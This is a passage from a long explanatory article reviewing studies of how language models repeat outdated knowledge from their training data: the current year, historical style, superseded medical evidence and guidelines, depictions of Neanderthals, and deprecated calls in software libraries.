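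The 1.7% comes from one small model and mostly from years that no user would need. The estimate from verb tense always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could not match a stated year of 1900, but it did match 2029. Results for other models varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B followed the stated year 100% of the time in its direct answer and 1.1% of the time in its verb tense. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were 100% and 53.3%. One of Google's Gemma models followed the stated year more often in its verb tense (39.9%) than in its direct answer (23.1%). A prompt doesn't always override what a model has memorised, and model size alone doesn't predict when it will.

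A model's direct answer about the year can be hard to correct. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a session in which an early version of Google's Gemini 3 kept denying that the year was 2025. He supplied articles and images, but its replies dismissed them as fakes until he turned on the search tool. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite Karpathy and the programmer Simon Willison on refusals caused by a model's mistake about the date. In Karpathy's case, newer text was missing from the training data, not outnumbered by older text, but the two problems can look the same to a user.

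### Projecting the present onto the past

Researchers who use language models to study history face the opposite error. Most text online is modern, so a model may describe an earlier century in modern terms. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could write like people from 1831 to 1930, using 866 questions based on 187 books, diaries, newspapers and other texts of the period. Each question came with a context, such as an American encyclopedia from 1897. A separate program then estimated a date for each answer from its style.

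GPT-4o, from 2024, wrote in a style that was on average 79 years too modern. The error fell to 28 years for GPT-4.1 in 2025 and 4 years for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Some of the remaining errors make the writing too old-fashioned. Characters in imitation Victorian novels say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real ones would not, and women are exaggeratedly pious. On tasks that required writing a passage, the best model scored 71.7, while genuine passages average 90.

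Training only on old text does not solve this by itself. Talkie-1930, a model whose training text stops at 1930, was still 13 to 30 years too modern, depending on the version. Underwood and colleagues suggest that its data contains more books from the end of the period than from the beginning. If so, the cause is the same as in the profession example, except that here recent records outnumber older ones.

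For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small Polish models on 3.1 billion words from 1800 to 1918. The largest was much worse at predicting words from after 1918 than words from the period, while two modern Polish models showed no such difference. It also kept the old spelling when it continued a text from the period, which the modern models did only in part. Some documents with library catalogue dates before 1919 turned out to be newer, so those dates alone were not enough to exclude later text.

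The evidence from historical weather reports is harder to interpret. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six language models 702 passages, mostly in German, from 1500 to 2000. The models rated the temperature from −3 to +3 relative to what was normal at the time, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of climate historians. On average, all six models rated passages from before 1800 colder than the historians did, and most rated later passages warmer. Each model's ratings rose relative to the historians' by between 0.13 and 0.34 points per century, but the year of the passage explained only 1–5% of the variation in the errors.

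Creanga and Dinu attribute the trend to a present-day assumption that the models apply whatever the date of the passage. As evidence, they report that removing explicit dates from the passages hardly changed the trend in the four models they retested. But an assumption that ignored the period would shift every century by a similar amount rather than produce a steady trend. The models may instead have recognised the period from the old spelling and expected colder weather in earlier centuries, because they had learned that the climate has since warmed. Creanga and Dinu also mention that words for weather may have changed meaning, and that part of their sample after 1900 has a different mix of cold and warm months.

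### Adding dates and changing the order

If a year in a sentence lets a model separate old text from new, developers could add dates to the training text. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, tested this with records of 25,000 invented people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. Some models trained on each person's records in date order, and others trained on all the records shuffled. In some versions, each record began with its year.

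The benefit of a date depends on the order. Zhao and Zhu measure it by how much knowing the year reduces the smallest possible prediction error:

R = L(without year) − L(with year)

L is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose a person worked for one company for ten years and another for the next ten. If the training text is shuffled, a model without the year can do no better than give each company a probability of one half, so L is log 2. With the year, L falls to 0, so R, the reduction in L from knowing the year, is log 2. If the text is in date order, almost every stretch of it concerns only one of the companies. R is then close to 0, and training does little to make the model use the year.

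Models trained on shuffled records with dates answered questions about all the tested years well, while models trained on the same records in date order did well on the latest period and poorly on earlier ones. However, the models trained in date order were easier to update, needing 27–58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact. Date order therefore has an advantage for someone who wants only current answers, while a historian would prefer shuffled text with dates. The largest model had 682 million parameters and the records were very regular, so the figures may not carry over to web text.

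Language models retain some trace of the order in which they learned things. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that models' internal numbers reflect how recently they learned something, and that after fine-tuning the models could report this with 80% accuracy. But training order matches chronological order only if someone has arranged the text that way. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes 26 models trained this way, one for each year from 1999 to 2024. The first learned only from text up to 1999, and each later one continued training on newer text.

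### Fine-tuning and editing a model

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether changing a finished model could shift both the year it gives when asked directly and the year its verb tense implies. When they fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 on examples with shifted years, its direct answer came within a year of all eight target years, which ranged from 1988 to 2223. The year implied by its tense matched only one target, 2029, and came within three years of two others. For distant targets, it returned to about 2020.

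Researchers also tried weight editing, which changes selected numbers inside a model to alter particular associations. Editing the model's direct answer about the year corrected that answer for all eight target years, but its use of tense still implied a year between 2020 and 2023. Editing its use of tense brought the implied year within six years of every target, but the model still answered 2022 or 2023 when asked directly. No method reliably changed both. A developer who checks an update only by asking the model for the year could therefore miss that the rest of its language still fits the old date.

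### Continuing pretraining on newer text

Continued pretraining trains an existing model on more text of the kind it first learned from. Öncel and colleagues continued pretraining six models on web pages from dumps made after each model's cutoff. They then asked the models questions based on daily news from before and after the cutoff. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

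| Model | True/false, before cutoff | True/false, after cutoff | Multiple choice, before cutoff | Multiple choice, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | +16.7 | +12.2 | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | +7.7 | +5.1 | −1.0 | +4.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | +7.7 | +4.8 | +3.4 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +3.0 | +4.9 | −2.6 | +6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.3 | +1.9 | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.5 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +1.2 |

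The multiple-choice results are better evidence that the models learned new facts, because five of the six models improved more on newer questions than on older ones. On true/false questions, the three models that improved most gained more on the older questions, which new facts alone can't explain. Öncel and colleagues point to the old pages in the new dumps, which gave the models another chance to learn their contents.

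Average performance on 13 general tests changed by no more than 0.01 for any model, but some losses don't show in the averages. On true/false questions about events after the cutoff, OLMo2-7B changed 25.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong. More text was not necessarily better, since a selection of six billion words and word pieces from the best pages did as well as a broader one of 40 billion.

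*TiC-LM* (2025) comes closer to testing the share of old text directly. It trains models on one Common Crawl dump after another, with or without "replay", which mixes text from older dumps into the new. Without replay, the models became much worse at predicting the older dumps. Replay made them worse at answering questions about fast-changing subjects, such as the programming tool PyTorch, but better on mathematics and on NumPy, a more stable tool. As with the college records, the best amount of old data depended on how quickly the subject changed, so no single proportion of old text would suit every subject a language model is asked about.

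## Medical advice and Neanderthals: chatbots repeating superseded research

A question such as "Do long-term antibiotics prevent urinary tract infections in children?" contains no date to help a language model tell an earlier conclusion from a later one. Researchers have tested which conclusion models repeat, mostly in medicine, where reviews and guidelines appear in dated versions. Their results conflict. On questions from one set of reviews, most models fit the superseded conclusions slightly better than the current ones, but on questions from treatment guidelines, every model fit the current advice better.

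### Why an old finding can outnumber its correction

Websites, news reports and later studies repeat a finding for as long as people believe it. Suppose a medical review comes out at the start of 2005, and ten new web pages a year repeat its conclusion. At the start of 2018 an update reverses the conclusion, and all ten new pages a year then repeat the updated one. By the end of 2023 there are 130 pages with the old conclusion and 60 with the new, so 32% of the pages are correct. That share doesn't reach half until the end of 2030. If half the writers don't notice the update, the share is 16% at the end of 2023 and never reaches half.

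In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) looked for this pattern in the public training data of OLMo 2, the model whose text mentions 2008 and 2010 more often than any later year. They searched the data for the titles of thousands of reviews published by Cochrane, an international organisation that summarises medical evidence. The earliest reviews had the most mentions on average, and the number fell almost steadily with the year of publication. Updated Cochrane reviews often keep their old titles, so a title search can't always identify which version a page cites.

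Copyright and paywalls also affect which research a developer can collect. For *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, Magnani and Clindaniel (2025) gathered journal literature on Neanderthals from 1900 to 2023 from the digital library JSTOR. They could download only 378 articles in full, most of them from 1927 or earlier, because works from 1927 had just entered the public domain in the United States. Full texts were easier to get again from the early 2000s, when open-access publishing began to spread. A developer who used only free articles would therefore get very old research and some recent work, with little in between.

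Magnani and Clindaniel expect this to make AI output more archaic. The effect would be strongest in fields where the important corrections came between the 1930s and the 1990s. In medicine, paywalls probably matter less for a review's main conclusion, because the abstract states it and the PubMed database provides Cochrane's abstracts for free.

### Cochrane reviews that changed their verdict

A systematic review gathers the studies on one question, judges their quality and combines their results. Cochrane updates many of its reviews as new studies appear. Vladika and colleagues collected the abstracts of all Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to turn each review's objective into a question and label its conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". This gave 16,501 questions with answers.

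Cochrane had published more than one version of the review for 1,535 questions, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. For instance, the verdict on antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections was "not enough information" in 2011 and "supported" in 2019. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked and corrected the verdicts for all 512.

Vladika and colleagues put the questions to eight models without giving them any documents. They compared the answers first with the old verdicts and then with the new ones, using the F1 score. For each verdict, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of it that were right, and recall (R) is the share of questions with that verdict that the model got right. Then

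F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives the average over the three verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its last column is the share of answers that matched the outdated verdict.

| Model | F1, old verdicts | F1, new verdicts | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
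| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |

Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, although the difference for Mistral was tiny. PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral leaned towards the old verdicts despite extra training on biomedical papers. The training cutoff can't explain much of this, because nearly all the new verdicts date from before 2023 and the models' training data extended into that year.

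OLMo 2, one of the two exceptions, is hard to explain by repeated copying. It is the only model whose training data Vladika and colleagues could search. They found that the data mentioned older reviews more often, yet the model's answers matched the new verdicts better.

### Outdated, or only cautious?

The percentages in the last column are also less striking when compared with chance. With three possible verdicts, a model that answered at random would give the outdated one about a third of the time, and on 512 questions its figure would usually fall between 29% and 37%. Only DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and Mistral are clearly above that range.

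A model's tendency to give one answer can also make it seem outdated or up to date. The most common change in verdict was from "not enough information" to a definite answer, as one would expect when research accumulates. "Not enough information" was the old verdict for 237 of the 512 questions but the new verdict for only 160. A model that knew no medicine and always gave this answer would score 21.1 on the old verdicts and 15.9 on the new ones, so it would seem outdated by 5.2 points. A model that always answered "supported" would seem up to date by 4.8 points. The differences for seven of the eight models lie between these two figures. The exception is Llama 3.3, which scored 7.4 points higher on the new verdicts.

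A model can therefore look outdated because it is cautious, or current because it is confident, regardless of what it learned about the research. At least one of the prompts encouraged caution by telling the model to say when the evidence was insufficient. Questions whose verdict changed directly from "supported" to "refuted", or the reverse, would give a cleaner test.

The models' written explanations are better evidence. When asked whether probiotics protect very premature babies from a dangerous bowel disease, Mistral said they do and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. That review had strongly recommended a change in practice, but its 2023 update called for more large, high-quality trials. Vladika and colleagues read many such explanations and report that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. This can't be checked for every model, since GPT-4o mentioned Cochrane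 in only two answers, compared with 783 of Mistral's 16,501.

In another example, Llama 3.3 gave an answer that was wrong, though Vladika and colleagues describe it as outdated. It said doctors do not recommend that people with sickle cell disease routinely take drugs to prevent malaria. Cochrane found very little direct evidence on the question in 2006, and in 2019 it concluded that they should take the drugs where malaria is common. Neither review concluded that they should not, so the model was not repeating the older finding.

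### Treatment guidelines

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) got a different result with guidelines, the documents in which professional societies tell doctors how to treat a condition. They linked successive guidelines by the same society on the same subject and had language models extract 721 differences between an earlier version and the latest one. Each difference became a multiple-choice question with five options: the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong ones, and "I don't know". They asked each question with the options in three different orders, to keep the order from affecting the result.

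All 14 models chose the current recommendation far more often than the outdated one. The table shows five of the models and leaves out invalid answers.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Wrong at any time | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |
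| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |

Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question so that the correct answer was the earlier guideline's recommendation. Accuracy fell to between a quarter and just over half of what it had been. They also asked some of the models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right time in only 3.6% of cases. In 12.7%, it endorsed only the new recommendation for every year, even years before it existed. It never endorsed only the old one for every year. Such a model would be little help to a doctor judging whether a treatment in 2012 followed that year's guidelines, but its error is to apply current recommendations to the past.

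Most of the strong models' mistakes still come from outdated guidance. When GPT-5 picked a wrong recommendation, it picked the outdated one 84% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. This is partly because a real former guideline is more plausible than an invented alternative.

Accuracy also fell steadily the newer the current guideline was, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training data, while older guidelines have had more time to be cited. Vladika and colleagues found a similar decline on their full set of questions, with lower average scores for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Both declines are consistent with models learning recent research less well. Like Zhu and colleagues' results on forecasting questions, however, they don't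 show that models give the older answer instead.

### Why the two tests disagree

The choice of models explains little of the difference between the two tests' results, because GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B were each given both tests. GPT-4o gave the outdated answer to 39.4% of the Cochrane questions and 7.6% of the guideline questions. Even among the guideline questions where the model chose either the old or the new recommendation, GPT-4o chose the new one 86% of the time and Qwen 71%.

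The questions differ in several ways. Guan and colleagues named the guideline and its year, and a date can shift a model towards newer text. That is probably not the main reason, because naming an earlier year did much less to shift models towards older text. The options may also have revealed the answer. Korean guidelines on obesity changed as new drugs became available, for example, and an option that includes a new drug can't be the older recommendation. A model could choose that option because it sounds modern, without having learned the guideline. The Cochrane questions offered only three general verdicts, which gave no such clues.

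New guidelines and Cochrane updates also reach the public differently. A medical society that issues a new guideline usually announces that it replaces the old one, which gives hospitals, textbooks and websites a reason to follow. A Cochrane update may pass almost unnoticed, or may confirm what doctors were already doing. GPT-4o and Mistral gave the 2019 verdict on malaria and sickle cell disease, but they could have learned it from earlier clinical advice, written when Cochrane still considered the evidence too thin. Neither research team measured how widely each change was publicised, so this is a guess.

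Guan and colleagues could compare two guidelines only if both were available in full in PubMed Central, a free archive. Their test therefore leaves out guidelines behind paywalls, which a model is least likely to have learned from. The test's favourable results may not apply to those guidelines.

### The race term in kidney formulas

Doctors usually estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, using the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product. According to Stanford HAI's *the complexities of race adjustment in health algorithms*, the two most widely used formulas, MDRD and CKD-EPI 2009, also raised the estimate if the patient was Black. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* reports that the increase was 21.2% for MDRD and 15.9% for CKD-EPI. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise be 55 got 64 from the 2009 formula. Doctors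 commonly treat a value below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease, so the adjustment could hide or delay a diagnosis. In 2021, a new version of CKD-EPI dropped race.

Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked four chatbots nine questions about race and medicine, five times each. When asked how to calculate kidney function, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both recommended using race in some runs, even when the question didn't mention it. Some answers defended the practice with false claims about Black people's muscle mass. By then the new race-free formula was about two years old, while the 2009 formula had been in circulation for twelve years before the new one appeared.

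Other errors in the same test have less to do with the age of the data. All four chatbots described differences in skin thickness between Black and white people that don't exist. This is a persistent misconception, not a standard that medicine adopted and then withdrew. But all four correctly denied that white people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback in post-training may have corrected answers on the most sensitive subjects.

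Because the formula multiplies its terms, it is possible to measure how much weight a model gives to race. With creatinine written as Scr, the CKD-EPI formula has the form

eGFR = μ × min(Scr/α, 1)^β₁ × max(Scr/α, 1)^β₂ × γ^age × δ [if female] × ε [if Black]

The last factor, ε, was 1.159 in the 2009 formula, and leaving race out means setting it to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so linear regression can estimate each term from a model's answers. Han, Kim and colleagues did this with 20,000 simulated patients in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026). GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for otherwise identical patients, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 22.7% higher, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's were 0.8% higher.

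GPT-4's figure is close to the old CKD-EPI adjustment. Claude's is close to the 21.2% adjustment in the still older MDRD formula, which would be a simpler explanation than the stronger racial bias that Han and colleagues see signs of when they compare it with CKD-EPI. Both models' estimates included a race adjustment but were otherwise rough guesses, not accurate calculations with any formula. They averaged 111.7 and 108.9, well above the 97.4 that the 2009 formula gives for these patients and the 92.7 from the 2021 formula.

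Gemini's result shows that a model trained while old text was still plentiful doesn't have to repeat the adjustment. All three models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots. Some specialised medical models of that period did better on parts of Omiye and colleagues' test. In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024), Google's Med-PaLM 2 answered questions on lung capacity, brain size and the genetics of race without inappropriate racial content, although some other faults remained.

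Whether a formula is superseded also depends on where the patient lives. *Impact of switching from the CKD-EPI2009 to the EKFC equation* (2025) reports that European laboratories commonly use the 2009 formula without its race term, and that the 2021 formula is less accurate for people who are not Black. A chatbot that recommends the 2009 formula could be repeating withdrawn American practice or describing current European practice, and the only way to tell is whether it includes the race term.

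### What retrieval repairs

With retrieval, a program searches for documents when the user asks a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Vladika and colleagues tried the simplest version on five models, adding the abstract of the first article that PubMed returned for each of the 512 questions. F1 on the new verdicts rose for every model, with the smallest gain for DeepSeek V3 (3.2 points) and the largest for Qwen 2.5 (16.2 points). Qwen, the smallest of the five models, went from last place to first, but its F1 was still only 42.2. The first search result may be an older version of the review or a different study, and the search covers the same literature, in which old papers have had longer to accumulate.

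More elaborate search tools did not reliably improve accuracy on the guideline questions. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with two systems that can search medical databases and select what to look up. One of them, ToolUniverse, raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3% (the starting figure is higher than in their main test), while the other, Biomni, lowered it to 76.6%. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by about one point either way. The tools helped more with superseded guidelines, where GPT-5 with ToolUniverse improved from 37.7% to 51.9%. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the system found the right guideline, but a web search added documents that conflicted with it.

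Even if a search finds the right guidance, the model must still apply it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested that step alone in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. Their dataset, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes in recommendations, taken from guidelines in Guan and colleagues' data. They gave each model the earlier recommendation and the relevant passages of the updated guideline, and asked for the current recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the change.

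| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included every part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

All 14 models had a gap of at least 20 percentage points between the first and last columns. Two surgeons reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, and their judgments showed an even wider gap than GPT-5's. They judged 144 answers incomplete and 61 of those also clinically incorrect.

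Little of this gap is historical-data bias. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. More often, it left out a condition or misstated how strong the recommendation was. It was much less likely to reproduce longer recommendations in full, as one would expect when a model has to summarise and is asked to be concise. When an answer did include outdated content, the model may have copied it from the earlier recommendation in the prompt rather than recalled it from training. Outdated content was most common, at about 11%, when the new guideline had changed only the strength of a recommendation or widened the group of patients it applied to.

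Zeng and colleagues also instructed Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority. Answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but the share that included every part of the change stayed almost the same. Such an instruction is easy to add and makes the model repeat old advice less often, but it doesn't help a system that has retrieved only the old guideline.

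### Neanderthals in text and pictures

Archaeologists have revised their view of Neanderthals more than once. Early twentieth-century museum displays showed them as stooped and brutish. Since the 1950s, researchers have paid more attention to the complexity of Neanderthal behaviour, though they still dispute how sophisticated Neanderthals were. Magnani and Clindaniel wanted to know which period's view of Neanderthals a chatbot would give.

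Magnani and Clindaniel had GPT-3.5 write 100 paragraphs about a day in the life of a Neanderthal, and another 100 after telling it that it was an expert on the subject. They also had DALL-E 3, an image generator, make 100 pictures for each of four prompts. The prompts differed in whether they asked for expert knowledge and whether the program rewrote them in more detail. For comparison, the researchers collected 2,063 abstracts of scholarly works that mention Neanderthals, published from 1923 to 2023.

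To compare pictures with abstracts, they used CLIP, a model that represents both images and text as lists of 512 numbers and gives similar lists to a picture and a caption that fits it. The distance between two lists, a and b, is

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. For each text or picture, they calculated its average distance to the abstracts of each year. They then took the 20 closest years and averaged them. The texts came out in the early 1960s and the pictures in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

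These dates can mislead because each is an average of the 20 closest years. No picture can be dated later than 2013.5, the average of the latest possible years, 2004 to 2023. The average can also be a year that the output doesn't resemble at all. A text closest to ten years around 1930 and ten around 1994 would get a date of 1962. If the closest years were picked at random, their average would tend to fall near the middle of the period, in the 1970s, which is only ten or fifteen years later than the dates the texts received.

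The form of the texts may affect their apparent date as much as their content does. Magnani and Clindaniel asked for a one-paragraph story, and GPT-3.5 wrote about families who hunt, mend clothes and gather round a fire. Recent abstracts are full of genetics and technical terms, so a plain story might look closer to older scholarship even if every statement in it were up to date. When the researchers sorted the abstracts into topics, 82% of the ordinary texts and 51% of the "expert" ones fitted none of them. Dating a current museum leaflet the same way would help to separate the effect of style from that of content. If the leaflet were also dated to the 1960s, the date would reflect the style of popular writing.

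The researchers found clearer evidence of outdated ideas when they inspected typical pictures. Most showed stooped figures with thick body hair and brow ridges too heavy for any Neanderthal, much like drawings from the early twentieth century. Most of the figures were muscular men, and women and children were almost absent. The pictures also included thatched roofs, ladders, glass vessels and metal tools, which appeared tens of thousands of years after the Neanderthals. The texts contained fewer obvious errors, but the distance measure had dated them about 25 years earlier than the pictures, so the two methods give different answers about which was more out of date.

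Copyright doesn't explain the dates well either. If a shortage of free articles had shaped the texts, they should resemble research from before 1928 or after 2000, but they resemble research from the early 1960s. Popular books, films and websites that repeat an old image of Neanderthals are a more likely source, particularly for the pictures, but OpenAI has not published the training data of either model.

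Asking for expertise helped somewhat. The "expert" texts mentioned more plant foods, shelters outside caves and child care, which is closer to current research, and the pictures made from rewritten expert prompts had less exaggerated features. GPT-3.5 and DALL-E 3 evidently contained better information than they gave by default. Both are now several generations old. Newer models did far better than GPT-4o in Underwood and colleagues' test of historical writing, so results from GPT-3.5 are weak evidence of what a current model would write about Neanderthals.

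## Program code written for old versions of software libraries

Code written for an old version of a library stays correct as long as a project keeps using that version, whereas a medical guideline is out of date for every patient once a medical society replaces it. A language model that helps with programming therefore needs to be able to write code for both old and new versions, and to identify which one a project requires.

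### Libraries, versions and calls

Programmers save work by using libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for tasks such as drawing charts or solving equations. A library consists of functions. A program "calls" a function by giving its name, followed by its parameters (the data and any settings) in brackets. The functions and parameters that a library offers to other programs are its application programming interface, or API.

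Libraries come in numbered versions, and a new version may add functions, remove them or change their parameters. SciPy, a library for scientific computing, used to have a function that sorts numbers into ranges and counts how many fall into each. A program could apply it to a list of ages like this:

`scipy.histogram(ages)`

SciPy's developers later removed the function and told users to call the one in another library, NumPy:

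`numpy.histogram(ages)`

With a recent version of SciPy, the first line stops the program with an error. Other outdated calls keep working for years. Developers often mark a function as "deprecated" before they remove it, meaning that it still runs but they advise against using it.

### Why public code favours old usage

Language models learn programming largely from public code, which accumulates as other text does. Many projects also keep using an old version of a library long after a new one appears, because upgrading takes work and may break something. New code for these projects has to use the old calls, so the amount of old-style code keeps growing after the library has changed.

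In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) examined how outdated the library versions used by projects are. They collected about 70,000 requirements files, in which Python projects list the libraries they need, often with exact versions. The listed versions were spread over most of each library's history, and many were several years old. Some of the projects are probably abandoned, but a model can still learn from their code.

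### Accuracy on old and new versions

Cipollone and colleagues then tested 13 models on 29 versions of three Python libraries: PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Each of the roughly 125,000 test items required a model to do one of three tasks: fill in a missing call in real code from a public project, name a function from a description, or list all of a function's parameters in a particular version. The models had no tools and answered without extended reasoning.

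The researchers separated functions that were identical in every version from functions that developers had added, removed or altered. The table shows average scores for six of the models.

| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
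| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 |

Cipollone and colleagues describe the gap as 7 to 10 points even for the strongest models, slightly more than these averages suggest for the top two. The gap was wider for newer versions because accuracy on changed functions fell while accuracy on unchanged functions stayed about the same. On PyTorch, the gap grew from 7.5 points in the oldest version to 24.8 in the newest for GPT-5.1, and from 5.6 to 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Extended reasoning raised the scores, but the gap still widened at about the same rate.

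The newest versions came out close to the models' training cutoffs or after them, but Cipollone and colleagues conclude that missing training data doesn't fully explain the decline. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did worse on newer versions, even though their training data extends past the release of every version in the test. Among models whose cutoff fell within the period, accuracy on changed functions dropped by 4.8 points before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it, so missing data does make the decline worse.

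Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code existed for each version at the time of training, but they did not count how much of that code was in any model's training data. They also argue that if the training cutoff were the problem, accuracy would have fallen on unchanged functions too. This argument is weaker because a model can learn an unchanged function from code of any age.

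Stating the required version in the prompt made almost no difference. For three models tested on PyTorch, it changed accuracy on changed functions by between −0.1 and 1.6 points, or by 1.7 to 2.8 points with extended reasoning. This is surprising because, in the verb-tense test, a year at the start of a sentence was enough to change the tense that followed. This may be because public code usually states the version in a separate requirements file and seldom next to the call, so a model has few chances to learn which calls go with which version.

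Adding text from the library's documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. This text described the function the model had to supply, with the function's name and any mention of versions removed. The gain is weak evidence that documentation corrects outdated knowledge, because the description showed what the missing line should do, which the surrounding code may not have made clear.

### Outdated, wrong and invented calls

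Cipollone and colleagues checked every answer against a record of what each library version contained to find out whether models were using old calls. They call an answer anachronistic if the library had that function or parameter in another version but not in the required one. An invented answer uses a function or parameter that never existed in any version they examined. A third kind of error is using a function that exists in the required version but is not the one the code needs. The table gives results for PyTorch functions that had changed.

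| Model and task | Correct | Anachronistic | Exists, but wrong | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, choosing a function | 67.8% | 0.5% | 15.1% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.5, choosing a function | 90.4% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.1, listing parameters | 61.5% | 12.2% | – | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.5, listing parameters | 87.1% | 6.3% | – | 6.5% |

Models almost never gave anachronistic answers when choosing a function. When they had to list a function's parameters from memory, generally 6–14% of the parameters listed were anachronistic, while 7–42% were invented. In real code, where a call needs only some of the parameters, the anachronistic share was below 3%. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that models writing such calls leave out the parameters for which their confidence is lowest.

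These figures probably understate the influence of old code. When the code needs a newer function but a model uses an old one that still exists, the answer counts as "exists, but wrong". Cipollone and colleagues report that models often fail this way, choosing common functions that are valid in most versions. The scores can't distinguish models that favor the old function from models that never learned the new one.

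### When the prompt contradicts the training data

A programmer can also use the prompt to describe a change to a library. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow such a description or keep to the patterns they learned in training. The study used 270 changes to popular Python libraries, all released after December 2023, and 11 models whose training data ended before then. Each model had to write a short program using the new or changed function.

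With only a short description of the change, 74.64% of the programs included some attempt to use it, and 42.55% of those ran without an error. With the full documentation as well, the figures were 92.87% and 66.36%. Multiplying the two rates in each case suggests that roughly 32% of all programs adopted the change and ran in the first case, and 62% in the second. A short description may not list the parameters a new function needs, so the low figure in the first case isn't necessarily due to a conflict with old patterns.

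The models had the most trouble with changes to existing functions. Even with documentation, only 58.19% of the programs that adopted such a change ran, compared with about 77% when the task was to replace a deprecated function with another. The overall share of programs that ran rose from 66% to about 74% when the models were asked to reason first and then check their own code.

Ashik and colleagues classified the failures that remained with the best prompt. In 195 cases, the program did not adopt the change. Of these, 42.1% did not follow the prompt's specifications, 16.4% used only the old call and 12.3% mixed old and new calls. Most of the rest contained invented or irrelevant code. In another 781 cases, the program adopted the change but failed to run, and almost half of those errors were unrelated to the change.

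By this count, old calls appear in only 56 of 976 failures, or about 6%. The true share may be higher, because the categories of ignoring a change and using the old call overlap. In one case counted as ignoring the prompt, GPT-4o mini had received the documentation for a new NumPy function, `unique_values`, but called the older `unique` instead. Even if every program that ignored the prompt had used old calls, the share would be 14%. Some of the wrong parameters in the other programs may also have been outdated, but most failures had other causes.

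Older models relied more visibly on deprecated calls. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2025), cited by Ashik and colleagues, found deprecated calls at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. Those earlier models were completing code without up-to-date information about the library, so the result is a poor guide to how current models behave.

### Versions with known security flaws

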